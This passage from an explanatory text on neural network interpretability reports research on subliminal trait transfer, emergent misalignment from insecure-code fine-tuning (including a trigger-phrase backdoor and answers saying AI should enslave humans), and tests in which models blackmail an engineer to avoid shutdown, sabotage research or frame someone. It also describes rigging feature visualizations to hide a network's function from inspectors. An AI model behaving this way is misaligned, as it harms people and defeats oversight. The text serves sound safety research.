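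The method also transmitted worse traits. A teacher that often gave harmful answers produced lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of harmless questions, compared with less than 1% for students in the control groups.

The trait generally failed to pass to a student built on a different model, though it did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share their starting weights. If the numbers contained a hidden code that any model could read, the trait would have passed to other models too. The trait also failed to pass when a model only read the lists in its prompt.

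The researchers proved why shared starting weights matter, for one small training step. Let Δ be the change that turned the original model into the teacher, and ∇f(x), as in the path kernel, the slopes of the output. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about ∇f(x)·Δ. A step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

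η (∇f(x)·Δ) ∇f(x)

The component of this change along Δ is proportional to (∇f(x)·Δ)², which can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input.

Suppose a teacher and a student are linear models with two weights, both starting at (0, 0). Earlier training has moved the teacher to (1, 2), so it outputs 2 on the input (0, 1), which stands for the question about animals. The student is trained only on the input (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the student to (0.3, 0.3). It now outputs 0.3 on the animal question, although that question was not in its training examples. In a deep network with different starting weights, the same change in output would require a different change in the weights, which need not have this side effect.

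A small student network learned to classify more than half of images of handwritten digits correctly, although its training used only images of random noise and outputs unrelated to the digit classes. With different starting weights, it learned nothing useful.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced subliminal learning in language models to a small share of the tokens, those where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of the loss mostly stopped the transfer. So did small changes such as rewording the prompts, which suggests the effect is fragile. Influence functions try to identify the influential examples, but here even a perfect method would return lists of numbers that look like any others.

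### From insecure code to harmful advice

In the owl experiment, a person can't see the trait in the data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used examples with a visible flaw, and the model learned something much broader than the flaw. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o never did.

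The controls show that the code alone didn't cause this. A model trained on secure code gave no such answers. A model trained on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it to teach a computer security class, gave effectively none. The two insecure-code training sets differed only in the requests, so someone who looked only at the answers in them would have predicted the same result from both.

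In another version, the training answers contained insecure code when the request included a certain phrase and secure code otherwise. The model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

Later research suggests why the model learned the broad trait. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one for the same size of change to the weights, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less. This resembles the linear model's tendency towards small weights, but here the change starts from a pretrained model. Making that model give harmful answers in general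 is apparently easier than making it give them only about medicine. OpenAI researchers also found features in a model that correspond to a harmful character and control the broad trait.

### Teaching Claude why

If narrow examples can spread bad behaviour, they might also spread good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, a report from Anthropic, using three fictional situations that tempt a model to do harm. In one, a model about to be shut down finds out about an engineer's affair and can use it for blackmail. In another, the model can sabotage research, and in the third, it can frame someone for a crime.

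The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model always behaved well. This reduced misaligned behaviour in the three tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The actions were as good as before, but the answers more often explained the ethical reasons for them. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

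A smaller set of example conversations, in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, did equally well without resembling the tests.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 22% |
| Good actions in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Good actions with better reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Good actions with better reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
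| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice-trained model also did best on a broader, automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The broader assessment matters because training on situations like those in the tests can reduce misbehaviour in the tests without changing behaviour much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such situations and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

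Kutasov and colleagues think that the reasons in the answers taught the model more than the actions did. An ablation of the advice data fits this view. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as without the advice data. Limiting each dataset to 8,000 conversations gave similar results, so differences in dataset size are an unlikely explanation. But the rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

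The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers suspect that where safety training has gaps, a model behaves the way its original training text portrays AIs, including those in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers say they don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations with the same content.

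### What has to be added to the examples

Predicting what a network will learn requires its architecture, its starting weights, the objective, the optimizer and the order of training, as well as the examples. The linear model with the input (2, 1) and the target 5 is small enough to change these one at a time. Every row below fits the example perfectly or almost perfectly:

| Training | Final weights | Prediction on (0, 1) |
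|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Different start: (0, 3) | (0.8, 3.4) | 3.4 |
| Different optimizer: Adam | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Different objective: a tiny penalty on the weights' absolute values | (2.5, 0) | 0 |
| Different architecture: each weight is a product of two, all starting at 0.1 | (2.42, 0.16) | 0.16 |

Adam rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients, so here both weights move equally fast. In the last row, each product grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so once one weight is ahead, the gap widens. Theodosis describes the same effect in deeper linear networks, where it favours solutions that use only a few directions.

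Showing the effect of training order requires a second example, say (0, 1) with target 3. Training on both examples together leads to the weights (1, 3). Training first on (2, 1) alone and then on (0, 1) alone leads to (2, 3), and the reverse order leads to (0.8, 3.4). On the new input (1, 0), the three models predict 1, 2 and 0.8. Order may matter for real networks as well. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) starts training with images as a newborn might see them, blurred and low in contrast, and gradually makes them clearer. It reports that the resulting networks rely more on shape.

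Anyone with all of this information could repeat the training and get nearly the same network. But predicting the result without running the training is much harder, and researchers can do it only for very simple models.

These choices may matter less for some of what networks learn. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same representations, and notes that several later studies dispute it. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) compared how 162 vision models represent similarities between objects. Some dimensions appeared in many of the models, and differences in architecture, objective, training data or size did not explain which dimensions these were.

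Networks with similar representations can give different answers. Gavrikov and colleagues point out that convolutional networks can classify by texture even when the layers before the final classifier contain information about shape.

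## Describing a neuron by the inputs that activate it

Even researchers who know exactly how a network was trained still have to find out what each neuron computes. They usually start by ranking the inputs in a large dataset by how strongly each one activates a given neuron. They then describe what the top inputs, called the neuron's activating examples, have in common.

In an image network, researchers often average a feature map's activations over all positions, so that each photograph gets one number, and look at the nine or so highest-ranked photographs. In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation at every token, so they look at short excerpts that contain the highest ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls looking at such examples the simplest way to explain what makes part of a network activate. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues warn in the paper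 that people may see a familiar concept in these examples when the network uses an unfamiliar one.

### Descriptions written by a language model

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons in its MLPs, far too many for people to describe one at a time. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the procedure:

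1. Take five excerpts of 64 tokens that activate the neuron most strongly. Change negative activations to 0 and scale the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts with these numbers and ask for a short description of the neuron.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and some text without the numbers, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

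Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on "Monday", 5 on "March" and 0 on three other words. Someone who saw only the top input might describe the neuron as "days of the week", which predicts 10 for "Monday" and 0 for the rest. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.875, although the description misses one of the two words that activate the neuron.

In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

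Most later methods build on this procedure, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025) and the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). One such method samples from the top 1% of activations instead of taking the top five excerpts, sorts the samples into five groups by meaning, and writes a description for each group. The neuron in the example could then get one description for days and another for months.

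Methods for image networks have developed separately. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) traces them back to Network Dissection, which uses photographs in which people have labelled every pixel. It finds the label whose area best matches the area where the neuron is active, scoring each match by dividing the overlap by the total area the two cover. If a neuron is active on 60 pixels, a dog covers 80, and 40 are in both, the score is 40/100 = 0.4. A newer system, MAIA, works out a description using a language model that can generate and edit images.

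Researchers still use short lists of top inputs. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes each feature from at most five samples, then tests whether a model given only the description can distinguish other activating samples from random ones.

### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried the manual version on BERT, the early transformer in which probes had found parts of speech. BERT's last layer represents a whole sentence with 768 numbers at the CLS token, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ranked 624,712 sentences by how strongly they activated each neuron. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

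For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each list looked coherent, so someone who used only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt their description of the neuron.

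To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Some of the top-ranked sets came from random directions, which are sums of all 768 activations with random weights.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
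|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 14% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. The top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though nothing in training singled out those directions. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the network's computation.

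The annotators may have imagined some of the patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions.

### Local and global patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings get similar activations and so form clusters. The four datasets also occupy largely separate regions, and a linear classifier could predict the source dataset of most sentences from their activations.

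An example with two activations per sentence, (*a*, *b*), shows how one neuron can produce two unrelated lists of top sentences. Let *b* be near 10 for Quora questions and near −10 for sentences from novels. The questions with the highest *a* happen to be about songs, clustered around (3, 10), while the novel sentences with the highest *a* are about people emptying their pockets, clustered around (3, −10). Ranking by *a* gives a tidy list in each dataset, but *a* doesn't measure whether a sentence is about songs, since a novel's sentence about a song could be at (0, −10).

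Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common, whatever sentence one starts from.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept is only a cluster. Sentences about it lie close together, but it doesn't become steadily more common in any direction.

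Top-ranked sentences aren't enough to tell these three apart, because each can produce ten similar sentences. When annotators had found a pattern in a direction, the distances between its top sentences were more like those between close neighbours than when they hadn't. This suggests that the annotators were often naming a cluster.

To look for global concepts, the researchers used the whole range of activations. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily less common from group to group. If the groups were in random order, this would happen 1.7% of the time (2 of 120 possible orders). It happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in each dataset alone, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four datasets.

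That is still far more than the roughly one in 13 million expected by chance if the datasets were independent. BERT therefore has some global directions, but most patterns that hold in one dataset fail in another.

Unusual sentences also distort the lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed those questions, so outliers are not its main cause. The full study covers only the last layer, but an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same problem.

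### How an accurate list can mislead

The description can be wrong even when every input in the list activates the neuron and the pattern is real. One reason is that the strongest activations may not be representative of the rest. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for dogs and 2 for cats. In a dataset with thousands of dogs, the top nine photographs will all be dogs, so the description will leave out cats. *Beyond Top Activations* mentions a method that would describe this neuron as "3 × dog + 2 × cat".

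The input that activates a neuron most strongly can look unlike anything the neuron normally responds to. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) repeats an example from Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that detects random noise. Suppose its activation measures how probable an image would be if every pixel varied randomly around grey. Grey is the most probable value for each pixel, so the strongest input is a plain grey square. But in an image of only 100 pixels, the chance that every pixel falls within half a standard deviation of grey is less than one in 10⁴¹, so the noise images that the neuron receives in practice look like television static.

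The dataset may also lack the input that would decide between two descriptions. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, consider a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score used five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. If 0.1% of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

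1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

So the wrong description would almost certainly get a perfect score.

To see how common this fault was, Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the description, and they searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. The neurons activated on only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

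Random pairings of neurons and descriptions scored about zero on the same test, so the descriptions contained some information. But among these 300, a higher score from GPT-4 did not mean a more accurate description. Vague wording also made some descriptions hard to test. More than 30% of those in the full set contain the phrase "related to", and it isn't clear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

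A longer list of examples doesn't help when two properties usually occur together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, point out that photographs with dog eyes usually contain dog faces too. A list of such photographs would look much the same for an eye detector as for a face detector. An image of a dog's face with the eyes covered could distinguish the two detectors, but few ordinary photographs show that.

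A list of the inputs that most activate a neuron doesn't show what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make the model capitalize the next word or help it count sentences. The top inputs would be the same in either case, so some newer methods also describe a neuron by its effect on the output.

Huang and colleagues tested how neurons affect a model's answers by swapping their activations. If some neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the values they have for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions usually had no more effect than randomly chosen ones, with a partial exception for numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect, but only when hundreds were swapped together. No single neuron changed the answer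 in any of the tasks, so the problem is partly with describing neurons one at a time and not only with the descriptions themselves.

A well-known "sentiment neuron" shows the same gap. It responded to whether a text was positive or negative, but Leavitt and Morcos cite a later study in which removing the neuron barely affected the network's ability to judge sentiment.

### Can people predict activations?

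If activating examples help people understand a neuron, people who have seen them should be able to predict how it responds to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that activated a feature map strongly and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made by feature visualization, which adjusts pixels to maximize or minimize an activation.

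The researchers had intended the photographs only as a baseline, but participants did better with them. Participants were also more confident with the photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Experts on convolutional networks did no better than other participants.

In the later study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether participants could tell which part of a photograph activated a feature map. Participants saw two copies of the photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

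| Task | With photographs | With synthetic images | With no reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the activating photograph, 18 references | 92% | 82% | Close to chance |
| The same task, one reference | 73% | 64–65% | |
| Choose between two covered copies, nine references | 66–67% | 67–68% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50% in every row. People can succeed in the first task by judging overall resemblance, because one of the two photographs comes from the top of the range and the other from the bottom. Someone who can't tell whether the neuron detects eyes or faces will still choose the dog. The second task removes much of this advantage, and the reference images then raise people's accuracy by only six to eight percentage points. Synthetic images were no better than photographs in this task, although they are supposed to isolate the cause of the activation.

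Borowski and colleagues note that they designed their experiment for the best possible performance, and that photographs with less extreme activations might give different results. The 92% is therefore evidence that people can recognize what strongly activates a feature map, but not that they can predict its activation on an ordinary photograph.

Larger networks don't seem to be easier to understand in this way. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared vision models in similar experiments and found that individual neurons did not become more interpretable with a larger model, a larger dataset, a different architecture or a different training method.

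### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

A synthetic image can also be unrelated to how a neuron responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding to InceptionV1 a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a doughnut.

The trick relies on a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during feature visualization. Let F be the activation of the original feather neuron, D that of a doughnut neuron, and k a large number. The added neuron A can then be written as

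A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

With k = 100, a photograph of a feather might give F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1. The first term is ReLU(−100) = 0 and the second is 8, so A responds to the feather. During visualization E is 0, so the second term is ReLU(F − 100) = 0 and A equals D. Changing pixels to increase A therefore produces an image of a doughnut.

The researchers could make the visualizations of last-layer neurons show any picture, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 neurons in a layer produce nearly the same visualization without changing accuracy. Someone could use such methods to hide what a network does from an inspector. Geirhos and colleagues mention that lists of natural examples can be manipulated too.

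They also tested the ordinary InceptionV1, since most networks have not been tampered with. They made a visualization for each class, such as "cat", and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, activations for the cat visualization differed from those for cat photographs about as much as activations for photographs of other things did. They became more similar only in the last third. The mismatch therefore extends beyond colours and edges, where a synthetic cat could reasonably differ from a real one, into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects.

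They also proved that, for neural networks in general, someone who knows only which inputs activate a neuron most and least, and the activations they produce, can't be guaranteed a better prediction for other inputs than the halfway point between those two activations. For example, suppose one neuron outputs x for every input x between 0 and 1, while another stays close to 0 until x reaches 0.9 and then rises steeply to 1. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but on the input 0.8 the first outputs 0.8 and the second outputs close to 0.

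This result concerns the worst case, which trained networks may not reach, and the participants who scored 82% with synthetic images did learn something from them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

### Pullbacks

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) attribute part of the problem to the gradient that feature visualization follows. They propose an alternative called a pullback, which starts from a particular photograph instead of random noise.

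For a single weighted sum, the weights themselves show which input the neuron prefers, as (−1, −1, 1, 1) does for the four-pixel edge detector. A deep network has no single set of weights from pixels to output. But on any one input x, each ReLU either passes its total on or blocks it. With those choices fixed, and leaving out biases, the whole network reduces to one table of weights:

f(x) = W(x)x

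The pullback of an output is its row in this table, written W(x)ᵀu, where u selects the output. It has one weight for each pixel, so researchers can display it as an image. In a transformer, the pullback also treats the attention weights as fixed, whereas the gradient accounts for how they change with the input.

In a ReLU network, the exact pullback equals the gradient, so it is just as noisy. The researchers therefore soften the ReLUs, but only when calculating the pullback, so the network's predictions stay the same. Suppose an output adds ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and the input is (1, −0.1). The gradient is (1, 0) because the second input is just below zero and its ReLU blocks it. Softening replaces the jump between 0 and 1 with a smooth curve. With one such curve and the setting used in the paper, the pullback is about (0.95, 0.43), which still includes the second input.

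To make the pattern clearer, the method takes a few small steps in the direction of the pullback and recalculates it after each one. After ten steps towards the class "ostrich", photographs without an ostrich acquired ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks. The ordinary gradient produced mostly noise under the same settings.

Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with pullbacks in four explanation methods and tested the change on three image classifiers, using five measures of quality. The change improved the results in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worsened them in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. The clearest improvements were in how well the explanations predicted the effect of changing the image and picked out the right region.

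These results are for the output classes of image classifiers, whose meaning is already known. Satkiewicz and colleagues leave hidden neurons and language models to future work. They don't measure whether people can predict an activation. A pullback describes the network's behaviour near one photograph, so anyone describing a neuron in general still has to choose which photographs to start from.

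### Why researchers still use these lists

Ranking inputs by activation takes little computation, since one pass through a dataset is enough to rank them for every neuron in the network. It needs no labels or prior idea of what a neuron might detect. Having a language model describe hundreds of thousands of neurons takes much more computation, and OpenAI calls its procedure "quite compute intensive".

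The lists also often show correctly what activates a neuron strongly, as the 92% result in the prediction experiment suggests. They can correct a first impression, as they did for the InceptionV1 neuron that turned out to detect the tops of cups and pans.

The critics mostly object to treating the first description as a conclusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, which takes little extra work and would have exposed the problem with neuron 221. Sharkey and colleagues treat any such description as a hypothesis to be tested.

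Leavitt and Morcos show how to make such a hypothesis falsifiable. If a network relies on individual curve neurons, ablating them should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and ablating the neurons that respond most selectively to curves should reduce it most. If the network instead represents curves as a direction shared across many neurons, removing that direction should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

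## Neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things

One neuron in the mixed4e layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, activates strongly on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A list of its activating examples would include both but wouldn't show why the neuron responds to both. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several kinds of input that a person would consider unrelated. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study's example of a neuron near the end of ResNet50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars.

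Polysemantic neurons make weights harder to interpret. The car detector in mixed4c was easy to explain because its inputs had simple names, such as windows and wheels. If a later neuron has a large positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron, the weight alone doesn't show whether it helps that neuron detect cats, cars or both.

For years the main explanation for these neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book from October 2026, describes a consensus that researchers have to stop treating single neurons as the units of a network. That month, one of the researchers who introduced superposition argued that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence.

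### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition in very small networks. Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, but later layers need three features: cat faces, car fronts and bridges. The layer can give each feature its own direction, 120° from the other two.

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Cat face | (0.5, 0.87) |
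| Car front | (0.5, −0.87) |
| Bridge | (−1, 0) |

A later layer can read a feature by using the feature's direction as weights and applying ReLU. For a photograph of a cat, the two numbers are (0.5, 0.87), so the cat reading is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 1. The car and bridge readings are both −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The calculation works the same way for a photograph of a car or a bridge, so two numbers are enough for three features as long as only one is present.

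If a cat and a car appear together, their directions add up to (1, 0), and the reading for each is only 0.5. If all three features appear, the sum is (0, 0) and every reading is 0. These errors matter little if the features are rare. If each appears in 1% of photographs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%.

The first number alone, treated as a neuron, is 0.5 for both cats and cars, so its activating examples are a mixture of the two, although the layer as a whole keeps them apart. The pairing is also arbitrary, because rotating all three directions by 120° would pair cars with bridges instead, and the layer would work just as well. If real neurons are like this, what a neuron responds to is weak evidence of how the network groups things.

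The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the toy networks, features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Two features can be stored in two numbers with no overlap, for example along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both directions are rotated by 45°, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The features still don't interfere, but the first number now responds equally to both. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation would change what the layer computes, which gives features some reason to line up with neurons. Features have no comparable reason to line up with the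 individual numbers of the residual stream.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

If features overlap, researchers have to find their directions before they can interpret them. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rewrite a layer's activations x:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here f is a list of feature activations, usually much longer than x, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are directions of length 1 and together form the dictionary. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, which favours using only a few of them. Some versions replace this second penalty with a fixed number of active features.

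The triangle shows how minimizing this loss can find the right directions. A dictionary of the three true directions reconstructs the cat activation (0.5, 0.87) with one feature at strength 1, so the penalty is λ. A dictionary aligned with the two neurons needs 0.5 of one direction and 0.87 of the other, so the penalty is 1.37λ. The penalties for cars are the same as for cats, and the penalty for bridges is λ with either dictionary. If the three are equally common, the average penalty is λ with the true directions and 1.24λ with the neurons, so training favours the true directions without anyone naming a feature.

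The same penalty also causes reconstruction error. With λ = 0.2, the loss for the cat is lowest when its feature has a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, so the reconstruction is too weak. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists reconstruction error, splitting and absorption among the method's known defects.

In splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature, such as "dog", into narrower ones, such as separate breeds. In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose the activation for a dog is the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. The sparsity penalty for using both features is 2λ. A single feature halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder may therefore use the single feature for dogs and leave its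 "animal" feature inactive. Someone who read the examples that activate the "animal" feature would see many kinds of animals and probably not notice that dogs were missing.

The reconstruction can miss a substantial amount. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

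Autoencoders also handle curved structures badly. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve in a language model's activations that runs from perfect rhymes for "-ore", such as "door", through near-rhymes like "car", to poor ones like "wire". The autoencoder features that reconstruct this curve have labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Human evolutionary history". A reader would be unlikely to guess from these labels that the curve is about rhyme.

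A readable feature doesn't prove that the network learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Other researchers avoid the second network. *NeuronScope* (2026) keeps the original neurons but treats each neuron's strong activations as a mixture of several meanings, and describes each meaning separately. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) changes the language model itself to keep only the strongest activations in each MLP. Most of the model's neurons then have a single meaning, and automatic descriptions of them score 0.866.

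### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this whole approach in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had worked on *Curve Detectors* and *Zoom In*, and had started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons. He argues that neurons mostly group related things, and that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

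According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a news report on the essay, fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate the neuron, while soft, round shapes suppress it. Another report, 高's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), attributes the older interpretation to ImageNet, which contains so many cats and dogs that feature visualization tended to add whiskers and fur to its images. This made the neuron look like an animal detector. The new analysis kept the optimization close to how real photographs activate the neuron and also examined the images that suppress it most.

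People can find something in common between almost any two things, as the BERT annotators did when they found patterns along random directions. Flames and water jets have little in common with cats or cars besides the V shape, so they are better evidence for it than the cats and cars are.

Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition, the car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should recover it from the combination, but he finds none that do. He now interprets these neurons as detecting whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which is often true of both cars and dogs. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition predicts.

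The late layers of InceptionV1 had been another reason for pessimism, since almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata trained new versions on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture but no increase in size, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons can't explain why the original neurons were so hard to interpret if a network of the same size avoids the problem. Whether a neuron is "easy to interpret" is still a person's judgement, but the difference between almost none and almost all is too large to depend much on how strict that person is.

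He also tested what happens when neurons are scarce by cutting one early layer, mixed3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. According to 高, one neuron then covered the curves and rings that had needed ten separate curve detectors, and two others covered round shapes. The neurons had become broader but not incoherent, whereas superposition would predict arbitrary mixtures.

This is a real problem for explaining that layer by superposition. But an early layer mostly detects simple shapes, so any mixture of its features will look more related than a mixture of cats and cars. And *Sparse Transformer*, which starts with neurons whose meanings are known, reports that compression produces polysemantic neurons in a language model.

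Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition called "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" among its activating examples would call the neuron polysemantic.

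Short steps can connect almost anything, so a plausible chain constructed afterwards is weak evidence. The chain is much stronger evidence if the neuron acquired its responses in that order. Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop over training and that the pattern held everywhere he looked.

### What counts as one thing

Cammarata and his colleagues estimated from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

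A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, an MLP neuron computes

activation = SiLU(g) × u

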